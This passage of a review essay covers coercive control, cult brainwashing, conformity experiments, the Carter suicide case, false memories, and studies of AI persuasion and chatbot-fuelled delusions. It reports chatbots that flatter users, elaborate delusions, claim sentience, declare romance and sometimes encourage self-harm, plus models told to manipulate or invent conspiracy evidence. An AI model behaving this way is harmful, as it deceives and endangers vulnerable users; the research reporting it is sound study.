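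*The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 studies. Coercive control had a correlation of 0.32 with PTSD symptoms and 0.27 with depression symptoms, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these moderate correlations gives the share of variation in symptoms associated with coercive control, about 10% for PTSD and 7% for depression. An earlier meta-analysis of physical violence between partners found similar correlations, 0.34 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression.

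Coercive control did not have a stronger link with illness than psychological abuse in general, although the researchers had expected it to because its victims are trapped. The correlations for psychological abuse were 0.34 with PTSD and 0.33 with depression. This counts somewhat against the view that being trapped makes words more harmful. But the questionnaires mostly cover particular acts, such as threats, and may not distinguish a threat made in a heated argument from the same threat from somebody who controls the victim's life.

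These correlations don't measure how much harm the controlling partner's words did. The meta-analysis used measurements from a single point in time, so the PTSD may have come first and made it harder for a woman to leave a controlling man. Many of the studies did not clearly account for other explanations, such as physical violence. Coercive control also includes stalking and taking someone's money, which do harm without words. The link with PTSD was stronger among people using shelters and other domestic violence services (0.40) than in the wider community (0.26), perhaps because the people who seek such help have suffered the worst abuse.

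### Coercive groups and the dispute over brainwashing

A group can dominate its members in much the same way. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for remaking people's beliefs, which many of the Westerners had experienced in prison. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he identified eight themes, the most basic being control of communication. The psychologist Margaret Singer later applied similar ideas to religious sects and self-improvement courses in the United States. In *The process of brainwashing*, she argued that such groups need only "words and group pressures", not prisons or violence.

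The following example roughly combines their accounts. A student who has just moved to a new city accepts an invitation to a friendly evening lecture. Nobody tells her that the group wants her to give up her course and work for it, and each request is only slightly bigger than the last. Over some months she sees less of her old friends, so fewer people are around to notice that she has changed. If she leaves her job and hands over her savings, she also comes to depend on the group for housing. The group keeps her busy from morning until late at night, and Singer thinks tiredness makes people lose confidence in their own judgement faster.

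Confession also gives a group control over its members. Lifton describes groups that set an impossible standard of purity and then demand that members confess to falling short of it. Members feel guilty, and only the group can forgive them. But Lifton thought that constant confession made people more secretive, because they had new doubts and resentments to hide.

By this stage, the group also controls most of the information that reaches her, and its doctrine has an answer to every objection. The group treats any doubts she has as proof that she is still impure. Lifton called the stock phrases that cut off such doubts "thought-terminating" clichés. In China, for example, officials could dismiss almost any wish for a private life as "bourgeois mentality".

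Each of these steps is plausible, but interviews cannot show that the steps overpower people. Lifton had no comparison group, and Singer conceded that the effects are neither permanent nor universal. Richardson, in *A Critique of “Brainwashing” Claims About New Religious Movements*, objects that Singer and others took a theory about prisoners and applied it to people who were free to leave, replacing physical force with "psychological coercion". Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, adds that accusations of mind control are largely interpretations of the facts. Whether somebody sees a weekend of singing, little sleep and constant praise as a retreat or as indoctrination may depend on whether they like the group.

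The sociologist Eileen Barker studied more than 1,000 people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church, often known as the Moonies, in London in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. If the workshops were irresistible, far more people should have joined. Some defenders of the theory reply that the pressure matters less for recruiting people than for keeping them, by making it hard to leave. The high rate of departures counts against that too, at least for this group, although people who leave a group may still have been harmed in it.

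The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatric association that publishes the DSM, had appointed Singer to lead a task force on the subject. It refused to accept the task force's report, telling the members in a memo that the report lacked "scientific rigor" and an "evenhanded critical approach" (American Psychological Association, 1987). One outside reviewer complained that "brainwashing" explained nothing. Another pointed out that the report gave no data to support its claim that a significant percentage of cult members were clearly harmed.

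The board wrote in this memo that it did not have enough information to take a position on the theory, so opponents go too far when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that psychologists have debunked brainwashing. Earlier that year, the association had signed a court brief against the theory, then withdrew within weeks. According to Fowler and Bigg (1989), it withdrew because the task force had not yet reported, and it never decided that the brief was wrong.

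Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to live in a coercive group, but they can test some of the conditions found in such groups, such as sleep loss. Frenda and colleagues (2016) kept some of their 88 volunteers awake all night and let the others sleep, then asked each to sign a statement falsely admitting they had pressed a forbidden computer key. Half of the sleepless volunteers signed when first asked, compared with 18% of the rested ones. The confession was trivial and the volunteers could go home afterwards, but the experiment supports Singer's claim that tired people are easier to pressure.

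Former members don't always agree that social pressure was the main problem. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small, intense groups on the edges of the LessWrong community. Most insisted that the main problem was the group's beliefs and that isolation only made it worse, whereas Taylor blamed secrecy more than the ideas.

Yet Brennan also found that groups from the same community tended to do well if they spent their time on practical work, such as learning to program. The troubled groups held long conversations about one another's psychology, some lasting ten hours. This suggests that the ideas did the most damage in groups with little else to do. But the practical groups may also have attracted people who were already more stable, and ten interviews are too few to be sure.

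### Why one dissenter can make a difference

The best evidence on group pressure comes from experiments the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. He showed people a line and asked which of three others was the same length. People answering alone hardly ever made a mistake. Asch then put each volunteer in a room with several people who were secretly working for him and all gave the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the group about a third of the time. Franzen and Mader got almost exactly the same result in 2023.

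When one other person in the room disagreed with the majority, volunteers gave the majority's wrong answer only 5–10% of the time. Volunteers also conformed much less when that person chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice, so seeing that it was possible to disagree was part of what helped.

In another version, the dissenter left halfway through. The volunteers then made more mistakes, but the increase was much smaller than when he stayed and joined the majority.

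Dissent also weakened obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In a well-known version, about 65% continued to the highest voltage. When two other participants refused to continue, only 10% did.

These experiments help to explain why controlling partners and groups cut people off from their friends. A woman whose husband tells her every day that she is mad, and whose in-laws agree, has nobody to contradict them. A sister who phones once a week and finds the idea ridiculous could make her doubt it, perhaps even between calls, without having to win an argument with the husband.

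This evidence has limits. Asch's volunteers were among strangers, and many of them knew the right answer but didn't want to stand out, so a dissenter may do more to free people to speak their minds than to change what they believe. Whether friends protect people is also hard to test outside the laboratory. PAHO reports that people with more support are less likely to develop PTSD, but those with little support may also be the ones whose partners were most controlling and drove their friends away.

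### Commonwealth v. Carter

Courts sometimes have to decide whether one person's words caused another person's death. In July 2014 an eighteen-year-old in Massachusetts died by suicide after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then seventeen, had spent days urging him by text message to go through with it. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

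The law usually treats suicide as the person's own free act, so nobody else is held to have caused it. The trial judge applied this reasoning to the text messages, deciding that the young man broke the link between them and his death when he became frightened and stopped the attempt. But Carter, who knew he was afraid, then told him by phone to continue, and he did. She did not call for help or tell him to stop. The judge found that this conduct caused his death, and the higher court agreed that her pressure had overcome his will.

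He had stopped before she spoke and resumed afterwards, which is better evidence of causation than most individual cases provide. It is still not conclusive. He might have resumed without her, because he had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before. Nobody recorded the call, so the main evidence of what Carter said was a message she sent to a friend about two months later, which her lawyers argued was unreliable.

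Carter's lawyers also argued that the conviction punished her for speech alone, which the First Amendment protects, and that Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime. Critics find this circular because the usual examples are words that help carry out some other crime, such as a robber's demand for money, whereas her words were most of what she had done wrong.

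Critics also worry that such a rule could extend to a husband who tells his dying wife that he understands her wish to end her life. The Massachusetts court replied that its reasoning did not cover people who offer support to a mature adult in that position. Minnesota's highest court drew a different line in 2014, when it struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it.

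The Massachusetts ruling depended on details that few cases will share. The listener was vulnerable and close to the speaker, who knew he was afraid and gave him an instruction during the attempt. Families who sue chatbot companies over a suicide also have to show causation, though usually under civil law, which has different rules.

### False memories of abuse

Words from a trusted person can also change what someone remembers. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that depression, eating disorders and many other problems were often signs of childhood sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, meaning pushed out of conscious memory. They tried to recover the memories through hypnosis, guided imagination and dream interpretation. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article, describes patients who had known of no such abuse before treatment but came to regard hunches as recovered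 memories of long histories of it.

Suppose a woman sees such a therapist about her depression. He suggests that someone may have abused her and asks her to picture how it might have happened. At first she knows she is imagining it, but after several sessions the scene is vivid, and familiar enough that she mistakes it for a memory. If she doubts it, he tells her that denial is common among victims, so her doubts count as further evidence, much as they do in Lifton's groups. She may end up grieving over abuse that never happened and cutting off her family because of it.

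This therapy reached a lot of people. Patihis and Pendergrast (2019) surveyed 2,326 American adults, and about 5% reported that, in therapy, they had recovered memories of abuse that they had not had before. Some of those memories may be true. People sometimes go for years without thinking about real abuse, or choose not to mention it. When Linda Williams interviewed 129 women whose childhood abuse had been documented at the time, 38% did not report it in the interview.

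Memories of abuse that surface in therapy seem less reliable than others. Geraerts and colleagues (2007) looked for independent evidence of abuse, such as another victim of the same person. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse and 37% of those who had remembered it unexpectedly outside therapy. They found none for the 16 people who had recovered their memories in therapy. That group is small, and a lack of corroboration doesn't prove a memory false, since most abuse happens in private.

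Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) tested whether suggestion can create a memory by giving 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three, and the researchers had invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping centre at around the age of five. Six people came to remember the invented event fully or partly. Scoboria and colleagues (2017) reanalysed transcripts from 423 people in eight experiments of this kind and judged that 30% had formed a false memory. Another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened.

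How often these experiments create a false memory depends on what counts as a memory. Brewin and Andrews (2017) reviewed such experiments and concluded that only about 15% of participants formed what most people would call a full memory. A larger version of the shopping-centre study later reported false memories in 35% of people, but Brewin and Andrews replied that many of them had recalled few of the suggested details. Some may have been thinking of a real occasion when they got lost.

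A more basic objection is that getting lost is common and plausible, while sexual abuse seems neither common nor plausible to somebody who doesn't remember any. Pezdek and colleagues (1997) persuaded three of 20 people that they had once been lost, but none of 20 that they had been given an enema as children. Researchers cannot ethically try to implant a memory of abuse, so no experiment can measure how often it would work. However, the experiments involved only two or three short interviews, while a patient might see her therapist every week for years. Some former patients also later withdrew their accusations, which suggests that therapy has implanted false memories of abuse, though nobody knows how often.

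Chatbots can plant false details as well. Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then asked some of them misleading questions, such as one implying that the robbers had come by car. Some people got these questions in a survey and others from a chatbot that agreed with their wrong answers and elaborated on them. People questioned by the chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who took the survey, and more than three times as many as those who were asked no misleading questions. The number in the chatbot group was about the same a week later.

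In a later experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read articles. Those who then discussed the articles with a chatbot that inserted false information formed more false memories than those who read a misleading summary. The two experiments tested memories of a stranger's crime and of a text people had just read, which are much easier to alter than memories of one's own childhood.

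## How persuasive AI systems are, and how persuasion differs from harm

The chatbot that misled people about an armed robbery gave them false memories but did not make them ill. Similarly, there is now good evidence that AI can change people's opinions, often by more than skilled humans can, but very little evidence about whether this harms anyone.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

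An estate agent who wants a widow to sell her house could show her the repair bills and the prices of nearby flats, then leave her to think it over. That is rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. If he tells her that a loving mother wouldn't leave her children such a burden, he is manipulating her, because he is using guilt to bypass her reasoning. If he falsely says that the council plans to build a road past her bedroom, he is deceiving her, which means deliberately causing a false belief. If he threatens to break her windows unless she signs, he is coercing her, because he is taking away her options rather than changing her view of them.

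These definitions follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers. The study classifies deception as a type of manipulation and coercion as separate from it.

They also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of undermining someone's ability to decide for herself. The agent's remark about loving mothers does this even if the widow ignores it and keeps her house. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the result is bad for her, for instance if she sells too cheaply. Neither is the same as psychological harm, since a widow who sells too cheaply may feel no distress.

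The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but only when the outcome is serious. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met. Somebody must market, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. The distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat significant harm as a separate condition, and the Act's preamble mentions damage to psychological health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. A chatbot that uses guilt to keep someone talking for five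 more minutes has therefore done process harm but probably hasn't broken this rule, whereas one that uses guilt to talk a patient out of necessary treatment might have.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI who was trying to change their mind, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

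The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them favorable conditions. Some were the best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. Others were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. There were also 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

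The table shows how far each group moved listeners' opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
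| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance. The 4.1-point gap after coaching is based on comparing them with the AI in the second experiment alone. The same method gives a gap of 6.0 points before coaching. The best individual debater was about four points behind the AI's average.

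These are substantial changes for a 15-minute typed conversation. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. But the AI's lead of four or five points over champion debaters is not obviously superpersuasion, meaning an ability to change minds well beyond that of the most persuasive humans.

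The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The money was real, but the amounts were small. The canvassers also had to type, without the voice and face they may rely on at work.

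Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

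### Why the quantity of information seems to matter

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to human speed and message length. It did as well as the coached debaters, with a plausible range from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. So the AI's advantage probably didn't come from special insight into its listeners. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* supports this conclusion. In its experiments, AI changed people's real beliefs more than humans did, apparently without having to work out what the listener knew or wanted.

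A faster writer can fit more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. But the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, and groups that make more claims may differ in other ways.

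Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They randomly told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values worked less well than that basic instruction.

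Nobody knows exactly why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might strengthen the case a little. A long list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. By the definitions above, the first explanation is close to rational persuasion, while the last is closer to bypassing a person's reasoning.

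Tailoring arguments to the listener mattered much less. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about the listener's views and background never added more than one point. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that when GPT-4 had personal information and one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 beat its human opponents 64.4% of the time. That figure compares an AI with humans, so it doesn't show how much the personal information helped.

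A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how developers had trained it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. When they had a second AI pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at every turn, the effect of a small, freely available model rose from about six points to nine, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model.

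Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues but could not reply to them. Personalised texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, though texts from a model specially trained on persuasive writing were more persuasive than those it produced before that training. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which conversations worked no better than one basic argument.

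### False claims and conspiracy theories

The methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 study also made them less accurate. Listeners may not notice the inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion on beliefs that were nearly all false. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In one experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. When the researchers told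 the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points and the fall stayed at about 11.

When allowed to invent evidence, three newer models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. A fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Arguing for a false answer seems to reduce humans' persuasiveness more than that of AI systems. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 81% of attempts when they argued for the true answer to a question and 71% when they argued for a false one. Human persuaders succeeded in 59% and 34%, though these human figures come from only 178 attempts.

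Even a large rise in belief in a conspiracy theory is very different from a delusion, because evidence can still reverse it. Costello and colleagues had an AI correct its false claims straight after the conversation, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, 99% confident after GPT-4o had argued for it, and 10% confident after the correction. Talking with the models that promoted the theories also had little effect, if any, on people's willingness to publicly share a post supporting one. These experiments don't show how firmly people would have held the beliefs if the correction had come a month later, or never.

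### Whether manipulative tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues varied how the AI argued, rather than which side it took, as the conspiracy experiments had. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them talked with Gemini 3 Pro after researchers had given it a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Another third talked with the same model after researchers had given it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one option.

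In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions changed people's minds about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. They also got similar numbers of people to agree to sign a petition.

The results for money and health were less consistent. Instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements, but made no clear difference to most other outcomes. On health, the model without these instructions strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply well to another.

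People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on the world around them. These are only correlations, and a model may use guilt because the listener is already resisting. But they fit the wider finding that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how often it succeeds. A company that searched its chatbot's messages for these tactics would find process harm but learn little about outcomes.

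The study also measured outcome harm only indirectly. It counted everyone who moved towards the model's goal, including people who had accepted a good argument. The investments and supplements were fictitious because the researchers could not ethically talk people into a choice that would really harm them. So the experiments show that manipulative AI can change decisions, but not how often those decisions would hurt anyone.

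### Whether only susceptible people are at risk

If AI could persuade only an unusual minority, most people would have little to fear from it. The title of a 2026 paper by Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues claims roughly this limit: *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the study, 770 Italians talked with an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Most stayed about as convinced of their original arguments as before. Those who trusted AI more, and who were more agreeable and outgoing, said the conversations had changed their opinions more.

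This evidence does not support the word "only". The main result is that some kinds of people reported more change than others, which could be true even if everyone changed somewhat. The researchers describe no comparison group that did without the AI, and they asked people how much their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after. The website also encouraged participants to challenge the AI early in each conversation, which may have made them harder to persuade. A statistical model that included personality, background and features of the conversation explained only about a third of the variation in reported change, so it would predict poorly who is safe.

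Larger experiments suggest that AI can persuade most kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the listeners in their 2026 study into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, politics and psychological traits. The AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. This comparison doesn't directly measure susceptibility, but the AI could hardly have outperformed humans in a group it couldn't persuade.

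Costello and colleagues measured susceptibility more directly, by comparing belief in a conspiracy theory after the AI had argued for it with belief after the AI had argued against it. The gap was 39.1 points in the quarter of people who seemed easiest to persuade and 17.5 in the quarter who seemed hardest. Like Carrillo and colleagues, they found that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and political views made no reliable difference.

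Group averages can hide people whose opinions barely change. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from the AI. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their opinions, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. However, the study's clustering method sorts people into groups even when no natural boundary separates them, and someone who holds firm on one topic may give way on another. It therefore seems likely that people differ a great deal in how easily AI persuades them, but not that they divide into a susceptible minority and an immune majority.

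### From a changed opinion to an injury

None of these experiments tested whether anyone became mentally ill. They measured opinions, choices and small sums of money after short conversations with consenting participants. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI's ability to persuade is a good thing, and it can be. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much as the one that argued for them.

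If the effect of a conversation mostly fades within months, it usually won't be enough to cause lasting psychological harm. Repeated conversations might renew or strengthen the effect, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing. A short-lived belief can also do permanent damage if the person acts on it. For example, a patient who believes for a few weeks that her medicine is poison may stop taking it and relapse.

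The AI would also have to persuade the listener about her own life, which she knows better than it does. Few people know public policy in detail, and in the 2026 experiments the AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue. It would also be hard to produce 37 checkable claims about whether somebody's husband loves her. Still, when Moore and colleagues had 106 people choose a real decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, the AI moved their opinions more than an unrelated conversation did.

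For persuasion to cause psychological harm, the new belief would have to make the person ill, and many beliefs don't. The ADHD workshop didn't make students more distressed, for instance, whereas the warnings about wind turbines gave people real symptoms within minutes. Beliefs about one's own body or safety are more plausible causes of harm than beliefs about a tax or a moon landing, but researchers have mostly tested whether AI can change beliefs of the second kind.

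A rare injury could also go unnoticed, as in the REVEAL trial. Even if all 6,923 listeners in the 2026 study had talked with the AI and none had fallen ill, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 2,300. People who volunteer for online surveys may also be less vulnerable than those who turn to a chatbot because they are frightened. Volunteers in the most deceptive experiments also learned the truth before they left, a debriefing that people using chatbots at home don't get.

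A chatbot that changes nobody's mind might still do harm by agreeing with its user, a tendency called sycophancy. These experiments would largely miss that harm, because they mostly had the AI argue against people's views or about things they were unsure of. Someone who is completely certain that his neighbours are spying on him would score 100 both before and after the conversation, even if the chatbot had helped him plan how to confront them.

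## How conversations with a chatbot can strengthen delusions

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed extraordinary beliefs over weeks of talking with a chatbot, for instance that they had awakened a conscious being inside it. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the cases mostly involve delusions, and less often the hallucinations or disordered thinking that can also occur in psychosis. The cases usually begin with everyday use, and the unusual beliefs grow gradually.

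### The feedback loop

A common explanation is that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's errors. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

A chatbot produces each reply by predicting what should come next in the conversation, so when a user offers an unusual idea, that idea influences the reply. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The chatbot is therefore likely to agree with the idea and add to it, perhaps with a reason, a technical-sounding name or a link to something the user mentioned earlier. To the user this looks like confirmation from somebody else, although most of it came from the user. The user then returns with a bolder version of the idea, and the next reply builds on that.

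In an invented example, Daniel, who works nights in a warehouse, keeps noticing the number 417 on receipts and parcels and asks a chatbot whether it could mean anything. The chatbot replies that he has spotted a pattern most people would miss, and that the digits add up to twelve, a number many traditions link with completion. Daniel had not thought of adding them up. He writes back that something in his life must be about to end, and the chatbot asks what that might be. When he says his contract finishes in April, the chatbot points out that April is the fourth month, which matches the first digit of 417.

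Daniel now feels that the evidence is growing, but none of it is independent of him. He supplied the number and the contract, and the chatbot added arithmetic and encouragement. His sister might have told him that he sees 417 everywhere because he is looking for it, and asked how he was sleeping. But he talks with the chatbot until dawn and has stopped ringing her. After two weeks, the conversation also contains dozens of the chatbot's own messages treating the number as meaningful, so another such message best fits the text so far.

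The sister matters for the same reason as the lone dissenter in Asch's experiments. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as ways chatbots might make psychosis more likely.

*Characterizing the spiral* separates three features of chatbots that work together in Daniel's case: copying the user's way of speaking, elaborating on the user's beliefs, and avoiding contradicting the user. The distinction is useful because a chatbot could agree with Daniel without adding up the digits, but adding them up gives him something new to believe. The paper offers the combination as a hypothesis, and there is less evidence for it than for each feature alone.

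### Why even a perfect reasoner could be misled

Daniel reasons poorly, but the loop doesn't depend on poor reasoning. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who always updates her beliefs correctly, given what she takes the evidence to be. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". In each round she states an opinion, usually the one she finds more likely, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence.

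A genuine piece of evidence points towards the truth three times out of five, so it multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, or reach odds of 99 to 1, the user needs 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it, because 1.5¹¹ is only about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. If the chatbot picks its evidence at random, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%.

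When the chatbot always supported whatever the simulated user had just said, inventing evidence if necessary, she became 99% sure of the false claim in half of the conversations and sure of the true one in the other half. In both cases her confidence came from the chatbot's agreement, which was no guide to which claim was true.

Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the chatbot has two true facts to choose from in each round and the user voices the false belief, the chance that at least one fact supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact chosen at random. When the user voices the true belief, the chance is 84%, so the truth still has an advantage, but an unlucky early run of evidence can overcome it.

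Warning the user about sycophancy also helped. If the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed and stopped trusting it. But if it flattered her in half of its replies or fewer, she kept learning from it without knowing which replies to ignore, so she was still more likely to become deluded than with an impartial chatbot.

This shows that agreement could be enough in principle, but not that this is what happens in real cases. The simulated user has no sister, and being 99% sure of something false about vaccines is not a clinical delusion.

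### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers listed 28 things a message might do, such as express a delusion or claim to be conscious, and had an AI model check every message against the list. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's judgements matched human raters' judgements 77.9% of the time.

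Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and did so at least once in all but one person's logs. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. More than 70% of chatbot messages counted as sycophantic, but the researchers included messages that simply restated what the user had said.

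The chatbot also declared romantic interest or close friendship to every user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Affection may prolong conversations, or people inclined to have long conversations may be more likely to become affectionate.

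The chatbots responded unreliably when users mentioned thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which happened in 69 messages. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

All of these percentages come from conversations that went badly. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, many of them through a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group of ordinary users, they could not tell whether claims of sentience are more common in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. They also had no diagnoses for the participants. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character, but the researchers couldn't tell from the logs what else was happening in that person's life.

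In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied whether the user or the chatbot was leading the other, using a very similar set of logs, again from 19 people. They compared two statistical models of how delusional messages follow one another: one in which the chatbot echoes the user without influencing them, and one in which each influences the other. The second model fitted the logs much better.

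A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of its messages, what it had already written raised the odds of another delusional statement more than sevenfold. Users' earlier messages affected their own later ones that strongly only about 3% of the time. So a user like Daniel may start the delusion, and the chatbot may then keep it going by staying consistent with what it has already written.

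This problem is somewhat different from sycophancy and suggests a different remedy, training models to admit that their earlier messages were wrong. But the analysis relies on timing. If a user's illness was getting worse for other reasons, the user's and the chatbot's messages might both become more delusional, and the chatbot's could help predict the user's without having caused them.

### How different models respond

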